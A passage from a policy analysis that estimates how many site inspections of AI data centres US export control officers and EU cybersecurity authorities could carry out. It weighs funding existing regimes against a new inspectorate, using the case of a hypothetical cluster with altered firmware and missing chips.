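Investment screening would catch none of the four faults, because nobody is buying the company. Direct inspection is clearly the best official remedy only for the altered firmware, though a careful operator could act sooner than inspectors. Inspection also works well as a follow-up for the missing chips.

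### How many sites officials could visit

The United States publishes the best figures on visits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* reports 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment. Export control officers posted abroad did about 88% of them. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) gives the number of these officers as 11 in 2025, with none assigned to dozens of countries. That is nearly 150 checks per officer over the year, or about three a week.

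At that pace, an officer can confirm that goods have arrived and ask who is using them, but cannot examine the firmware of 2,500 servers. The checks also cover all kinds of controlled goods. If BIS used a tenth of these checks for AI data centres, it could make about 180 short visits a year worldwide.

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress in July to increase the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65, the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, and the unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million. If all 65 officials worked at the 2025 pace, they could make nearly 10,000 checks a year.

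More visits would not help much if officials chose the wrong sites. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined checks connected with Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Eight specialists chose these checks, largely by searching millions of shipping records by hand. One considered transactions up to a year old, and another went back five years. The auditors found that checks covered less than 1% of exported items. BIS objected that this percentage is a poor measure of its work because most American exports, such as farm products, are outside its authority or pose little risk.

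BIS also reported bad results in almost 20% of the 676 Russia and Belarus checks, mostly because officers couldn't complete the check. They found signs of a violation in 38 cases, or about 6% of all the checks. This is still a good result for short visits, and it suggests that inspections can work when officials have some reason to choose a site.

Europe has far fewer people for this work. ENISA's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) lists 83 authorised posts, excluding contract staff, and a budget of €27.2 million. Under CSA2, the budget would average €49 million a year from 2028 to 2034, 81.5% more than in 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*. The agency would need much of the increase for other new tasks, including a vulnerability service and training schemes.

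The European Commission expects supervision under its reforms to cost public authorities across the EU up to €80 million over five years, after savings. That averages about €600,000 a year for each of the 27 member countries, enough for a few specialists. These specialists would also have to supervise energy companies, hospitals and many other organisations.

Detailed laboratory work is slower still. Judging by its staff and output in 2018, Britain's Huawei centre needed about one person-year for each product evaluation. An AI rack has at least five kinds of product with their own firmware, so evaluating one version of each would take about five person-years at that pace. Every site with the same versions could use the results, so one shared European laboratory would make more sense than 27 national ones.

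By a rough estimate, each site visit would cost about €110,000, excluding the operator's own costs. This is very little compared with a $620 million cluster. If a visit takes five inspectors three weeks, including preparation and the report, 30 inspectors working 44 weeks a year could complete 88 visits. ENISA's whole budget comes to about €330,000 per authorised post, and at that generous rate the team would cost just under €10 million a year.

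Baker estimates that there are 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide. If a tenth of them were in the EU, 30 inspectors could visit each one about once a year, but they would be far too few to cover every site with more than 16 chips, the limit in the draft AI treaty. Recruiting inspectors might be harder than paying them. heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU* reports that EU authorities already lack enough experts in IT security and AI. The European Economic and Social Committee wants any new ENISA tasks to come with specialist staff and a mandatory workforce plan, according to Digital Watch.

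Avellar suggests that BIS could accredit independent private auditors to do some of the inspection work, though no such accreditation system exists yet. Avellar would use cheaper checks first and reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports. The auditors would also need protection from commercial pressure, because a company that pays for its own inspection can hire a different auditor next time.

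### Whether to fund the existing regimes instead

These figures give opponents of a new inspectorate a good argument. Existing authorities have legal powers and sources of intelligence, but too few trained staff to use them fully. A new body would spend its first years writing procedures and competing with those authorities for experts. The money could pay for better databases and for more export officers and staff at NIS2 authorities, who could start work much sooner.

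Existing enforcement can also pay for itself. Peters (2026) told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the American enforcement unit received $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. About half of the penalties came from one case, against the chip-design software company Cadence, so enforcement may not pay for itself every year. Peters also wants higher maximum fines, which would increase deterrence without more visits. The current maximum is about $374,000 or twice the value of the illegal transaction, whichever is higher.

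Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, expects location features in chips to produce many false alarms, each of which BIS would have to investigate (Export Compliance Daily, *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement*, 2025). Dunlap instead favours more funding, stronger end-use checks and better records of how chips move through the supply chain. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, similarly wants more enforcement officers and modern computer systems at BIS.

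Supporters of inspections can reply that money has not fixed the weaknesses so far. In 2020, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had already criticised how BIS chose its checks. BIS agreed to write standard procedures, but the resulting guides only explained how to enter data. In the 2026 audit, 111 of the 157 files examined lacked supporting records in the main database. After officers could not complete 94 checks, BIS never added 15 of the companies to its internal watch list and took almost two years to add another. These are failures of management as well as funding. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) adds that BIS gave congressional auditors no analysis to explain how many staff it had requested.

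BIS funding also fluctuates. In spring 2025 the White House withheld $20 million, about a tenth of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Congress then raised the budget by 23% for 2026, Kamlager-Dove told a hearing (*RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*). A European government that relied on American officers to find missing chips would have no control over these changes.

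Export controls also depend on political priorities. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that BIS had added nobody to its Entity List of restricted companies since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 entries in 2023. She also blamed the current leadership for slow licensing, which took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. That criticism is weaker, because BIS reports an average of 60 days for 2024, before the leadership changed. But a new inspectorate would face the same political pressure, so that pressure is a better argument for legal independence than for creating another body.

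The altered firmware in the hypothetical cluster is the most convincing case for inspections. Sixty-five American export officers would be no more likely to find it than 11, because they do not look for tampering. More supplier reviews would not help either, because the manufacturer did not alter it. To find it, someone has to compare the firmware in the building with the version that should be there.

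Inspectors could work for an existing institution. A government could give its NIS2 authority a small technical team now, or several governments could share one. The team could inspect large cloud companies under existing law, and its results over two or three years would show whether tampering is common enough to justify a larger programme. It would not have routine access to private laboratories or military sites, even if the existing regimes received more money.
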